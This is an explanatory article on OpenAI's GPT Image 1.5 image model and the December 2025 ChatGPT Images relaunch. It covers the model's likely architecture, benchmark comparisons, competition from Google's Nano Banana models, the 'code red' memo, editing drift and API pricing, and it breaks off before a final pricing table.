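# GPT Image 1.5 and the December 2025 relaunch of ChatGPT Images

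## ChatGPT's image generator and Google's challenge, March to December 2025

GPT Image 1.5 was an OpenAI model that generated and edited images from written instructions. OpenAI released it on 16 December 2025 in ChatGPT and through its API, the paid interface that developers' programs use to call its models. OpenAI has since replaced it with newer models, and its developer guide, *Image generation*, now directs developers to the gpt-image-2.5 family.

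In its launch post, *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), OpenAI promised more reliable instruction-following, more precise edits and generation up to four times faster than with its March 2025 image generator. That generator had been enormously popular but had well-known faults. By December, OpenAI also faced competition from Google, whose image models were drawing people to Gemini, Google's rival to ChatGPT.

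### From diffusion to tokens

OpenAI's earlier image models, DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, were diffusion models. Developers train such a model by adding random noise to pictures and having the model learn to estimate the noise so that it can be subtracted. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step until an image appears, with all parts of the picture taking shape together. The user's prompt is converted into a set of numbers that steers each step. *GPT-ImgEval* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2025), an early study of the March 2025 generator, classes both DALL·E models among the systems that get these numbers from a "frozen" text encoder, a separate language component that stays fixed while the image model learns.

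OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts DALL·E, a diffusion model, with its successor, an autoregressive image generator built into GPT-4o, which was then the general-purpose model in ChatGPT. The addendum extends GPT-4o's system card, OpenAI's published account of the model's risks, safety tests and safeguards, to cover the new generator.

An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on those before it. The pieces are tokens. In text, a token is a word or a fragment of a word; in an image, it is a compressed description of some part of the picture. If x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of an image, the model treats the probability of the whole image as a chain of smaller predictions:

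p(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | x₁, prompt) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, prompt)

At each step the model estimates how likely every possible next token is, given the prompt and all the tokens so far, and picks one. Language models write sentences in the same way. The written request, an uploaded photograph and the earlier conversation can therefore all be part of the same sequence, and the model can draw on any of them while it produces the new image.

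OpenAI also bills developers by the token. In April 2025 it charged $40 per million tokens of generated image, or roughly 19 cents for a square picture at the highest quality, according to its *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025). At that rate, such a picture uses at most about 4,750 tokens.

The word "autoregressive" probably does not describe the whole system. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), includes a generated photograph of a whiteboard, with text that OpenAI staff had written into the prompt. The text is a proposal to model text, pixels and sound together with "one big autoregressive transformer" (a transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models). One of the two drawbacks listed is that the different media carry information at very different rates. The suggested remedy is for the transformer to work on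 compressed representations and pass them to a powerful decoder. A diagram at the bottom of the board runs from tokens through a transformer and a diffusion stage to pixels.

Yan and colleagues tested this idea. They used the same prompts to generate 10,000 images with a system that ends in a diffusion stage and 10,000 with one that predicts a coarse picture and then finer and finer versions of it. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, then showed it images from GPT-4o, which it consistently labelled as diffusion images. This is decent evidence, but the classifier had only two labels to choose from, so it would have given one of them even to images from a third design. OpenAI has not published the architecture, but this result and the whiteboard together suggest that the transformer produces tokens representing the picture and a diffusion decoder turns them into the final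 image.

### What the new generator could do

The addendum lists abilities that set the new model apart from DALL·E. The model could take one or more images as input and return a changed version. It could also follow detailed instructions, produce photorealistic images, and place legible text in a picture, including the labels of an instructional diagram.

Image generators had been notoriously bad at rendering text. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT's new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text* quotes an interview in which Asmelash Teka Hadgu, the founder of Lesan AI, gave a plausible reason: writing usually covers a tiny part of an image, so a diffusion model learns the patterns that fill more of the pixels. A misspelt shop sign adds very little to the model's training error, although a human reader notices it at once.

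OpenAI wrote in its launch post that GPT-4o could follow instructions involving 10 to 20 objects in one picture, while other systems struggled with about five to eight. It demonstrated this with a grid of sixteen items, including a polka-dot bow tie, a blue and white giraffe and the company's name in cursive. According to the post's captions, the grid was the best of five attempts, and other examples were the best of eight or about sixteen, so they show what the model could do on a good try rather than what a user would get the first time.

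Yan and colleagues ran a more systematic test. They had no API in early April 2025, so they wrote scripts that entered each prompt in a new window on the ChatGPT website and saved the results. One of their three benchmarks, GenEval, uses short prompts such as "a photo of a blue TV" to check whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and position. In the table below, "attribute binding" means giving each of two objects its own colour, and a perfect score is 1.

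| Model | Overall | Counting | Position | Attribute binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| HiDream-I1 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o improved greatly on DALL·E 3, above all in counting and placing objects. Its lead over other models is less impressive than the study's wording suggests, since HiDream-I1, another recent image model, came within 0.01 of its total score and did better at attribute binding. GPT-4o had a larger lead on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require outside knowledge, such as how an octopus behaves in danger. It scored 0.80, compared with 0.50 for the best dedicated image model.

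The change from diffusion to autoregression does not explain all of this improvement. Several autoregressive models in the same comparison scored lower than DALL·E 3 on GenEval, including LlamaGen at 0.32. OpenAI's explanation in March was that it had trained the model on images and text jointly, so that it learned how pictures relate to words and to one another, and had followed this with what it called "aggressive post-training". The architecture let the image generator share GPT-4o's knowledge of language and the world, and that knowledge may have mattered more than the order in which the model produces its tokens.

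### The launch of March 2025

OpenAI launched the feature as "4o image generation" on 25 March 2025 and announced it for both paying and free users. On 26 March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the images were far more popular than the company had expected and that free users would have to wait, according to Engadget's *OpenAI delays rollout of ChatGPT's image generator to free users* (2025). Two days later, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral image-generation AI is 'melting' OpenAI's GPUs* (Nolan, 2025) described temporary limits on use; GPUs are the processors that run such models.

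Much of the enthusiasm came from people uploading their own photographs and asking for them in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that Hayao Miyazaki co-founded. Fortune (2025) noted that Miyazaki had been outspoken in his disdain for AI-generated art. It also reported Altman's claim that one million people signed up for ChatGPT in a single hour on Monday 31 March. After its release in 2022, the chatbot had taken five days to reach its first million.

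Free users got access around the turn of the month, and Altman confirmed it on 1 April. Neowin's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT's integrated image generation to all users* (2025) found that the allowance was small and inconsistent. Altman had earlier suggested three images a day, but some users reported getting only one.

OpenAI later said that more than 130 million users had created over 700 million images in the first week, an average of five or six each. In *The new ChatGPT Images is here*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) credits the feature with 100 million new users in a week. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this claim but do not confirm it, because the user total includes people who already used ChatGPT.

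OpenAI released the model to developers on 23 April 2025 as gpt-image-1, and the whole generation is now known as GPT Image 1. OpenAI said that Adobe would offer it in Firefly and Express. Canva was exploring its use for turning rough sketches into finished graphics, and GoDaddy was experimenting with it for logos. Customers for this kind of work want specific changes to a particular picture, which was the task GPT Image 1 handled least reliably.

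### Cropping, colour and unwanted changes

OpenAI acknowledged some of the faults in its launch post. It warned that the model could crop long images such as posters too tightly, especially near the bottom, and often took up to a minute to make a picture. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI integrates image generation with GPT-4o for visuals* (2025) gives a fuller list of the limits OpenAI admitted. An edit to one part of an image might alter other parts, a face in an uploaded photograph might lose its likeness from one edit to the next, and text in non-Latin scripts might come out wrong.

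Users soon also complained that images tended towards yellow and orange even when nobody had asked for warm light. TechRadar's *Tired of that yellow tint in ChatGPT images* tested requests for a child's birthday invitation, a cat dressed as a Roman gladiator and a picture for a presentation, and found the tint to some degree in all of them. The suggested fix was to add "neutral white balance" or similar words to the prompt. Prompt Engineering Guide's *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide* also lists the tint, along with cropping errors and failed attempts to correct typos inside an image. Yan and colleagues guessed that the training data had an imbalance of colours, and TechRadar mentions another guess, that the model had seen many old paintings.

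When Yan and colleagues asked the model to return a picture unchanged, the result still differed from the original, sometimes in its proportions and often in lighting, colour or the identity of the person shown. ChatGPT let users mark the area to edit with a brush, but according to the study this did not help much, because the model still regenerated the entire image. Some other tools repaint only the marked region.

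The model's probable architecture may explain this. If the model first compresses an uploaded photograph into tokens, it loses some detail, which a diffusion decoder must then reinvent across the whole picture. Yan and colleagues add that diffusion models can struggle to confine a change to a small region when their guidance is weak or coarse. This explanation is uncertain, but it is consistent with the model interpreting requests correctly and still altering the rest of the image.

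A model could score highly on an editing benchmark and still have the faults that users were complaining about. In the study, GPT-4o scored 0.929 on Reason-Edit, a set of editing tasks, while the best earlier method scored 0.572. An AI model graded the edits, rating both whether they followed the instruction and whether the other regions stayed the same. Yan and colleagues warn that such a grader often overlooks shifts in dimensions and colour tone.

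*Understanding Generative AI Capabilities in Everyday Image Editing Tasks* draws on 83,000 requests posted on Reddit between 2013 and 2025, in which people asked volunteers to alter a photograph. Human ratings indicate that the best AI editors, including GPT-4o, could fulfil only about a third of such requests. The AI editors did worse on plain requests that called for precision than on open-ended, creative ones. They also struggled to preserve the identity of people and animals, and frequently retouched things nobody had mentioned. The estimate covers several systems together, including Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it describes the state of the technology in early 2025 more than OpenAI's model in particular.

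In the spring, OpenAI was ahead of Google at leaving the rest of an image unchanged during edits. Yan and colleagues ran the two companies' models through several rounds of edits, and both models' images drifted further from the original with every round. When asked to change only the colour of a chair, GPT-4o did so, while Gemini 2.0 Flash might also alter the chair's shape or move it. In another case, GPT-4o was asked to modify a chair at a computer desk but removed a decorative panel from the wall instead. Gemini removed the panel and other objects too. Gemini was clearly faster. These were a handful of examples rather than a systematic trial, but they indicate where the two companies stood in April 2025.

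### Nano Banana and Nano Banana Pro

Google changed that order in the second half of the year with two models better known by their nicknames. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI releases new image model*, dates the release of Nano Banana (officially Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) to August 2025, though some accounts give September. Google released Nano Banana Pro (officially Gemini 3 Pro Image) on 20 November 2025.

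Nano Banana became known for its realism. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Adds Realism to Its Powerful Image Generator* (2025) describes its images as virtually indistinguishable from real photographs and attributes this to its imitation of some of the flaws of smartphone photography. Yan and colleagues had found that GPT Image 1, by contrast, sharpened and enriched its pictures even when the prompt asked for a blurred or low-resolution one, and an image that is too crisp can look artificial. PetaPixel's article appeared in December, when both of Google's models were out, and did not distinguish between them, so some of the praise may belong to the Pro version.

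Nano Banana Pro competed with OpenAI in the areas where GPT Image 1 had stood out in March. Goldman reports that it went viral because it handled text in images cleanly and produced coherent diagrams and infographics. It also let people edit a picture instead of regenerating it, which addressed the most persistent complaint about ChatGPT's images. Willison judged in December that Nano Banana had eclipsed OpenAI's feature and that the Pro version had then widened the gap. Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI continues on its 'code red' warpath with new image generation model*, adds that Nano Banana Pro had reached the top of LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes.

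Google said that Gemini's monthly active users grew from 450 million in July 2025 to 650 million in October. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'* attributes part of this growth to new tools such as Nano Banana, and Goldman also describes Gemini gaining ground after the image model appeared. The timing is consistent with this, but the figures do not show how much of the growth the image model caused, because they cover every use of Gemini and come from Google itself. Nano Banana Pro cannot have contributed, because it did not exist until after October.

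Nano Banana may have become known beyond the technology press. Allie K. Miller, an AI adviser and investor, told *Fortune* that the entrepreneur Mark Cuban mentioned it at an event to an audience of thousands, most of them new to AI. Miller expected puzzled faces, but the crowd nodded. The anecdote proves little about market share, but OpenAI had reason to worry about it, because in March its own image feature had been the one people had heard of.

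### The "code red" memo

On Monday 1 December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's employees, telling them to put other work aside and improve ChatGPT. *The Information* and *The Wall Street Journal* reported on it first. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) then confirmed it through people familiar with the matter, one of whom said Altman had called for a "surge". Some later articles, including Bellan's, place the memo in November, but the reports from the first days of December agree on the 1st.

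OpenAI also faced competition beyond image generation. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro in November, and it outperformed ChatGPT on several benchmarks, while the AI company Anthropic was gaining business customers. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," Altman wrote, according to Fortune (2025). Google had declared its own "code red" three years earlier, when ChatGPT first appeared and seemed to threaten its search engine.

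Accounts differ on whether the memo made image generation a priority. *The Information* reported that it did. According to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025), which retells that report, Altman named personalisation for each user, image generation, and aspects of the model's behaviour such as speed and reliability. *The Wall Street Journal*, which had seen the memo, gave a similar list without images, at least as other outlets summarised it. Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI's 'code red' forces slowdown in health AI agents*, for example, lists personalisation, speed, reliability and a wider range of questions that ChatGPT could answer. Bloomberg reported that Altman left open exactly which fixes should come first.

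These versions do not contradict one another, since a newspaper may quote only part of a list. The claim that the memo made images a priority originates with one outlet, *The Information*, but it is credible. *The Information* was the first to report the memo, other outlets confirmed the rest of its account, and a new image model followed about two weeks later.

The reports agree on what OpenAI would postpone. The Associated Press (2025) lists advertising, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. The advertising delay was the costly one because OpenAI was not profitable, most people used ChatGPT for free, and its income from the product came from subscriptions. The company gave up a likely source of revenue for a time to keep the users it would later show advertisements to.

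OpenAI's executives played down the code red. On 9 December Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told a conference that it was about focus and promised a series of releases "starting fairly soon", as Fortune (2025) reported. In an interview for Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had declared such alerts before, whenever it wanted a "focusing effort on one particular topic". Staff were then to drop less important tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red'* (2025) mentions a milder "code orange" in October 2025, which supports Chen's description of the alerts as routine. But OpenAI had an interest in describing them that way, and this one delayed its advertising plans, which a routine alert would be unlikely to do.

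### Did OpenAI bring the launch forward?

OpenAI appears to have released the new image model ahead of schedule. On the day of the launch, Bellan wrote in TechCrunch that OpenAI had "reportedly" been planning a new image generator for early January 2026 and had accelerated those plans. Bellan does not name the source of the January date.

Goldman, writing the same day, ties the release to the memo and reports that staff were working on Altman's demand for a better ChatGPT within eight weeks. Goldman also writes that industry observers had been waiting to see whether an image model would arrive before the New Year, but does not report that OpenAI changed the release date. OpenAI does not mention the memo or an earlier schedule in its launch post.

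It is harder to tell how much the code red had to do with the earlier date. GPT-5.2, the language model that OpenAI released on 11 December, is a reason for caution. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that it was not a direct result of the code red, according to Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, even though it too looked like a product of the emergency. GPT Image 1.5 came out only fifteen days after the memo, which is long enough to move a launch date but hardly long enough to develop a new image model from scratch, so most of the work must have been under way before the memo.

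## What OpenAI released on 16 December 2025

On 16 December 2025, OpenAI released a new image model, GPT Image 1.5, and a new section of ChatGPT for making and editing pictures. It supported its claims for the model almost entirely with example prompts and the resulting pictures, sometimes shown beside the older model's attempt at the same prompt. OpenAI's *Le nouveau ChatGPT Images est disponible* (2025), the French edition of the launch post, gives the prompts in English. OpenAI gave figures for speed and price, but its only number for picture quality was a rough estimate about a single poster.

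### Why edits drift

OpenAI's main promise was that the model would change only what the user asked for when editing an image, and keep lighting, composition and people's appearance consistent in the first edit and later ones. This is difficult for a model that produces a new image every time.

DALL·E 2 could repaint the part of a picture that the user marked with a mask, and it left every other pixel unchanged. GPT Image models accept masks too, but OpenAI describes masking in its developer guide as "entirely prompt-based". The model uses the mask as guidance and may not follow its exact shape. In *Mask is completely ignored in the image edit api*, a thread about GPT Image 1 on OpenAI's developer forum, one user describes trying to replace an object in a photograph of a person and getting a toy in the wrong place and a third hand. The spring tests had shown that GPT Image 1 redrew the whole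 picture, so if a wall looked the same after an edit, the model had redrawn it accurately.

To copy a picture this way, the model must reproduce thousands of details that no prompt mentions, and it may lose some of them when it compresses the photograph into tokens. People are more likely to notice a small change in a face than in a brick wall, because it can make the person look like someone else.

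The errors build up because each edited picture usually becomes the starting point for the next edit. If every edit makes a picture yellower by the same small amount, the colour shift after nine edits is nine times as large as after one. If the shifts went in random directions, they would partly cancel, and the typical error would grow only with the square root of the number of edits, reaching about three times its original size after nine. The yellow tint of GPT Image 1 looks like a steady shift in one direction. Lost detail is worse in one respect, since a later edit cannot restore it unless the model can still refer to the original photograph.

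OpenAI's advice to developers still reflects this problem. The *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide*, written for a later family of models, recommends stating what must stay the same as well as what should change, refining one thing at a time, and checking the result.

Developers checked on launch day whether GPT Image 1.5 worked differently. In the forum thread *GPT-Image-1.5 rolling out in the API and ChatGPT*, one developer took a picture of a penguin, masked the space around it and asked for a mountain with a ski lodge there. After comparing the two versions, the developer concluded that the model had regenerated everything, including the part outside the mask. Later in the thread, another developer also found that the model redrew the whole image, and got better results by describing the change in detail without a mask. But this developer thought the new model was much better at keeping elements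 of the source picture consistent. These are informal tests by a few people, but their results agree. OpenAI seems to have improved how the model copies the source picture without making it repaint only the masked area.

A fault in the API's edit function complicates the early tests. Developers could set how much detail the model took from an uploaded picture, and the default was low, but for a little over three weeks the function applied the high setting regardless. One user in the thread noticed that an input picture took up 4,354 tokens instead of the expected 194, even with the setting explicitly on low. OpenAI's *Changelog* records the fault and dates the fix to 9 January 2026. The fault may explain some of the improvement that developers noticed in December.

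### Two men and a dog

OpenAI said the model excelled at five kinds of edit: adding, subtracting, combining, blending and transposing. It did not define them, but adding and subtracting are self-explanatory, and combining puts subjects from separate pictures into one. Blending presumably means merging different sources or styles into one coherent scene, and transposing means moving something from one picture or setting into another.

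The main demonstration used all of these in a chain of five prompts:

1. OpenAI started with photographs of two men and a dog and asked for a picture of them together, looking bored at a child's birthday party, in the style of a film camera from the 2000s.
2. It asked for "chaotic kids" in the background, throwing things and screaming.
3. It asked for the man on the left as a hand-drawn retro anime character and the dog as a plush toy, with the other man and the background unchanged.
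4. It attached a picture of an OpenAI sweater and asked for everyone to wear one.
5. It told the model to remove the two men and put the dog in an OpenAI livestream that looked like another attached picture.

The third prompt is the best test of preservation because it requires drastic changes to two figures and none to the man standing with them. The fourth is also demanding, since the model has to dress three figures in three different styles without turning any of them back into a photograph. The last step is easier than it looks because it removes both men and the party, leaving only the dog to compare with the earlier pictures.

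The requests are also playful, so they show little about the plain, precise tasks that AI editors had handled less well in the study of Reddit requests.

It is also unclear how many attempts the December demonstration took, because OpenAI did not caption the pictures with the number of tries. It had done so in March for a similar chain, in which edits turned a photographed cat into a detective and then a video game character. The first two pictures in that chain were the only attempts, the third was the better of two, and the fourth was the best of eight. These counts show how much selection can go into a smooth sequence, but they do not prove that edits get harder as a chain goes on, because the fourth prompt was also the most complicated.

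A second demonstration showed what OpenAI called creative transformations. OpenAI gave the model a picture of two men and asked for a golden-age Hollywood poster for a film called "codex", allowing it to change their costumes. OpenAI then asked it to change the actors' names to Wojciech Zaremba and Greg Brockman, two of the company's co-founders, and to credit Altman as director and Simo as producer. Changing the lettering was a sensible thing to show because GPT Image 1 often failed when users asked it to correct text in a picture.

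For businesses, OpenAI promised more consistent logos and said that an online shop could generate a whole catalogue of product variants, scenes and angles from one source image. As evidence, it offered an old and a new picture side by side and an endorsement from Hila Gat, head of AI research at the website builder Wix, who praised the model for following prompts faithfully and preserving composition and fine detail. One developer on the forum objected that a regenerated logo was no longer the logo. OpenAI had promised only "more consistent preservation", which allows small differences, so a company with strict logo rules would still need to paste in the real one afterwards.

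### A grid of 36 objects

OpenAI claimed that the model followed instructions more reliably than the first version and could therefore handle intricate compositions in which the relationships between elements mattered. It illustrated this with a six-by-six grid. The prompt names an item for every cell, including a praying mantis, a subway token, a mute icon, a steaming dumpling, the word "miracle" and the numbers 13 and 14.

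The prompt tests whether the model can recognise 36 very different things, draw each of them once, and put each in the right cell. A single omission could shift everything after it. Some items are easy to confuse, such as the skateboard helmet in the fourth row and the soldier's helmet in the fifth. The model also has to interpret the prompt correctly despite mistakes such as "grid grid" and "baththub".

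The new grid has 36 objects, up from 16 in OpenAI's March example, but only two have a specific colour, the green heart and the white dog. In March, 11 of the 16 had a colour or pattern. The new grid therefore hardly tests whether the model can give each object its own colour, which is the part of the GenEval benchmark where GPT Image 1 was comparatively weak.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT image model matches Google's Nano Banana Pro*, the new model got the arrangement right and the old one did not. That is a real difference between two pictures, but it does not show how often either model makes mistakes. If a model fills each cell correctly with probability q, and mistakes in different cells are independent, then:

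P(perfect grid) = q³⁶

A model that gets 95% of cells right would produce a perfect grid only about 16% of the time. But if someone made five grids and published the best, the chance that at least one was perfect would be about 58%. So a perfect example is quite likely even from a model that typically makes one or two mistakes per grid. To give an error rate, OpenAI would have had to run many different grids and count the mistakes, and it published no such count.

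### Small type and small faces

OpenAI said the model could render denser and smaller text. To demonstrate, it asked the model for a tall picture of a newspaper lying on a desk and supplied the article in Markdown, a plain-text format that uses symbols to mark headings, bold type and tables. The article, a few hundred words long, was the announcement of GPT-5.2 and included a table of ten benchmarks with two columns of percentages. OpenAI told the model to preserve all content, formatting and numbers exactly. In a second prompt, it asked the model to replace the article with one announcing GPT Image 1.5.

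The table makes this a harder test than a page of prose, because a reader can guess a smudged word from the rest of the sentence but can't tell from looking at a percentage that a digit is wrong. The model also had to turn the symbols into a newspaper layout instead of copying them. OpenAI did not publish a count of wrong characters, so checking whether the model followed the instruction requires comparing the picture with the prompt line by line.

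OpenAI also claimed more natural-looking pictures and better rendering of many small faces. It compared the old and new models on a crowded street in 1970s Chelsea, London, with a bus advertising the image generator. Everything was in focus, so a blurred background could not hide badly drawn faces. A developer on the forum also compared the models by zooming in on the small figures in crowd pictures. The new model's faces were much better and its colours seemed less sepia, but about 12% of the people in one picture had three arms.

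### The Images section in ChatGPT

OpenAI added a section called Images to the sidebar of ChatGPT's website and mobile app. Until December, people had made pictures by asking for them in a conversation, which they could still do. The new section offered dozens of preset styles and prompts, which OpenAI said it would update regularly to follow trends. A user could upload a photograph and pick a style without writing anything. This suited the way people had used the feature in the spring, when many of them wanted the same Studio Ghibli style.

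The Decoder reported that users could also start new pictures while earlier ones were still in progress. OpenAI mentioned this in the newspaper article it had the model typeset. The article also mentioned that users could upload their likeness once and appear in later pictures without searching their camera roll again.

OpenAI released the model to all ChatGPT users, including free users, from 16 December. It worked with any of the language models in ChatGPT, so users did not have to select it. Most users got the Images section at the same time, but OpenAI's English post said that Business and Enterprise customers would get it later. The French edition of the post does not mention this delay and announces both for everyone.

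OpenAI kept the earlier version of ChatGPT Images available as a custom GPT, a variant of ChatGPT that users open separately, as it had done for DALL·E in March. This let people keep using the old model if they preferred its look or had prompts that depended on it, and compare the two models on the same request.

In *The shift from text to more dynamic AI experiences*, an essay published on launch day, Simo wrote that many people first encountered ChatGPT by turning a prompt into a picture, but that the chat interface "wasn't originally designed for this". Images therefore got their own section, which was meant to work more like a creative studio, with its own screens for viewing and editing.

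Simo presented the launch as part of a larger change from a product based on text and conversation to a "fully generative UI", an interface that ChatGPT assembles to suit the task. Answers about restaurants or products would contain more photographs and side-by-side details. Users would be able to tap a person or place for more information, see a sports score or converted measurement at a glance, and edit a draft inside the conversation. Outside companies would supply more tools through a directory of apps. Simo did not mention Google or the code red in this account. It is an executive's description of her own company's plans, but she had been describing the same direction for some months, which fits the view that OpenAI was working on the launch well before Altman's memo.

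### Two names in the API

Developers got the model under two names, gpt-image-1.5 and chatgpt-image-latest. The first refers to a particular model, and OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT Image 1.5* lists a single dated version of it, gpt-image-1.5-2025-12-16. Fixed versions like this are meant to keep a model's behaviour the same, which matters to companies that have tested their prompts and want consistent pictures.

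OpenAI described the second name, *chatgpt-image-latest*, as pointing to the version of the image model used in ChatGPT, so it suited developers who wanted to match what ChatGPT users saw. But the model behind such a name can change without any change to the developer's program. By the time OpenAI had introduced gpt-image-2, the name was also misleading, because OpenAI called it the "previous" image model in ChatGPT and recommended the newer one.

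At launch, the two names probably referred to the same model or nearly the same one. OpenAI released them together and lists the same prices for both, but does not say that they were identical.

The release to developers was uneven. On 16 December several people in the forum thread got errors indicating that gpt-image-1.5 did not exist, and someone replied that it was still rolling out. On 19 December OpenAI added both names to the image tool of its Responses API, the interface in which a language model holds a conversation and calls other tools. For the first three days, developers could therefore request single pictures and edits directly but could not use the new model in a conversation through that API.

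### Admitted limits and missing information

OpenAI wrote that it had rerun many of the examples from its March launch and found clear improvements, though "results remain imperfect". One example was a Japanese anime-style poster of sea creatures at different depths. According to the caption in the French edition, the new picture still had scientific inaccuracies but was about 70% accurate, with much richer visuals and no excessive cropping. OpenAI had admitted the cropping fault in March. It did not explain how it arrived at 70%, or whether it was counting species, depths or something else.

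The Decoder lists more specific weaknesses that OpenAI acknowledged: longer stretches of text, unusual fonts, several faces in one picture, and content in different languages. Two of these qualify claims made elsewhere in the launch. The model could set a newspaper page and drew small faces better than before, but it was still unreliable with both long text and small faces. OpenAI said finer edits and more detailed results across languages were still to come.

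Some users also had trouble with art styles. One person on the forum could get close to a style that had worked in DALL·E 3 by supplying a reference picture, but not with a written prompt alone, and complained that newer models made everything look alike.

Neither the launch post nor the documentation page describes the model's architecture, size or training data, or gives a benchmark score. The documentation rates its performance as "highest" and its speed as "medium", but only relative to OpenAI's other models. Gabriel Goh, who had led image generation for the March launch, was again the research lead, and the version number suggests a revision of GPT Image 1 more than an entirely new model, but neither fact establishes how much OpenAI changed.

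One developer's billing record for a single edit shows 1,056 image tokens and 371 text tokens in the output, although the request was only for a picture. The model may write some kind of description or plan before it draws, but OpenAI has not said what the text is for.

Other companies made their own claims about how the model was built. MindStudio, which resells access to AI models, says in *What Is GPT Image 1.5?* that OpenAI built the model into the GPT-5 architecture, so that the same network reads the prompt and makes the picture. Imagine.art, another reseller, instead credits the model with GPT-4o's world knowledge in *ChatGPT Image 1.5*. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had described the model as powered by GPT-5.2, but the launch post does not say this and mentions GPT-5.2 only in the text of the sample newspaper.

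VentureBeat may have confused two parts of ChatGPT. GPT-5.2, then the product's newest language model, could call the image generator as a tool. The generator also worked with older language models, and developers could call it directly. GPT Image 1.5 was therefore probably not just GPT-5.2 under another name, but this doesn't show which language model, if any, OpenAI built it from.

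## Speed and price

OpenAI said that GPT Image 1.5 was up to four times faster than before, and that image inputs and outputs cost developers 20% less than with GPT Image 1. OpenAI's published prices show the discount, but for the first few weeks many edits cost more than with GPT Image 1. The speed claim is harder to check because OpenAI published no timings. The prices in this section are for the API, since ChatGPT users did not pay per image.

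### What one picture cost

OpenAI charged for generated pictures by the image token. The number of tokens depended on the picture's size and quality setting. Developers could set the quality to low, medium or high, or leave the choice to the model.

The developer guide from OpenAI gives one table of token counts for all the GPT Image models before gpt-image-2. GPT Image 1.5 therefore used as many billed tokens as GPT Image 1 for a picture of the same size and quality, and only the price per token changed. OpenAI charged $32 per million image output tokens for the new model. The older model's documentation page, OpenAI's *GPT Image 1*, lists $40. For a square picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels, the costs work out as follows:

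| Quality | Image tokens | GPT Image 1.5 | GPT Image 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 272 | $0.0087 | $0.0109 |
| Medium | 1,056 | $0.0338 | $0.0422 |
| High | 4,160 | $0.1331 | $0.1664 |

At high quality, the calculation is:

4,160 × $32 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.13312

4,160 × $40 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.16640

The new price is exactly 20% lower at every size and quality, because the token counts did not change. OpenAI's price lists round the two figures to $0.133 and $0.167. A high-quality portrait or landscape picture, which has 50% more pixels, costs about $0.20 instead of $0.25.

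The token counts follow a pattern that OpenAI's guide does not explain. A square picture has 16 × 17 tokens at low quality, 32 × 33 at medium and 64 × 65 at high. These counts would fit a model that divides the picture into a grid, uses one token for each cell and adds an extra token at the end of each row. The same rule gives the right counts for other shapes. A high-quality portrait picture has 96 rows of 65 tokens, or 6,240, and a landscape one has 64 rows of 97, or 6,208.

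If this reading is correct, one token covers a patch of 64 by 64 pixels at low quality and 16 by 16 at high quality. Each step up in quality doubles the number of tokens along each side of the image, which roughly quadruples the price. This would also explain why small lettering and distant faces need high quality, since a single token may cover a whole face at low quality.

### What an edit cost

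An edit cost more because the developer also paid for the input images and the prompt. For GPT Image 1.5, OpenAI charged $8 per million tokens for input images, down from $10, and $5 per million for text, the same as before.

It also charged $10 per million tokens for text that the model wrote, while GPT Image 1 has no price for text output. Developers did not receive this text, and one reported in *GPT-Image-1.5 rolling out in the API and ChatGPT* that a typical request used 200 to 500 tokens of it. The reseller fal tells its customers that the model uses these tokens to reason about the prompt. This is a plausible explanation for the text in the earlier billing record, though it comes from a reseller and not from OpenAI.

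OpenAI's *Images and vision* explains how the company counted the tokens in an input image for GPT Image 1, and the bills developers posted for GPT Image 1.5 fit the same rule. OpenAI shrank the image until its shorter side was 512 pixels, then counted the 512-by-512-pixel squares needed to cover it. The total was 65 tokens plus 129 for each square, so a square photograph came to 194 tokens, which cost about a sixth of a cent.

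That price applied with the input_fidelity setting on low. On high, OpenAI added 4,160 tokens for a square image and 6,240 for other shapes. The same photograph then came to 4,354 tokens, or about 3.5 cents, 22 times as much.

OpenAI introduced the input fidelity setting in July 2025 to help GPT Image 1 preserve details of input images. OpenAI's *Generate images with high input fidelity* (2025) includes examples of turning a mug on a desk olive green, removing the mug, and adding a sticky note to the monitor, all without disturbing the rest of the scene. OpenAI recommended the high setting especially for faces and logos.

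The surcharge equals the number of tokens in a high-quality output picture, so the high setting may work by sending the model the photograph a second time, encoded as finely as the pictures it draws. The low setting perhaps sends only a coarse version, which is enough to recognise a woman in a red coat but not to copy her face. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

At high fidelity, GPT Image 1 preserved the richest texture only in the first input picture, so OpenAI advised developers to combine several faces into one image before sending it. According to documentation that the forum developer quotes, GPT Image 1.5 did the same for the first five pictures. High fidelity could also interfere with edits. When OpenAI announced the feature on its forum, one user tried to replace a woman in a picture with another and found that the new face still resembled the old one unless a mask covered the original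 face.

The table below shows the price of a medium-quality edit of one square photograph, with a 60-token prompt and, for GPT Image 1.5, 400 tokens of unseen text.

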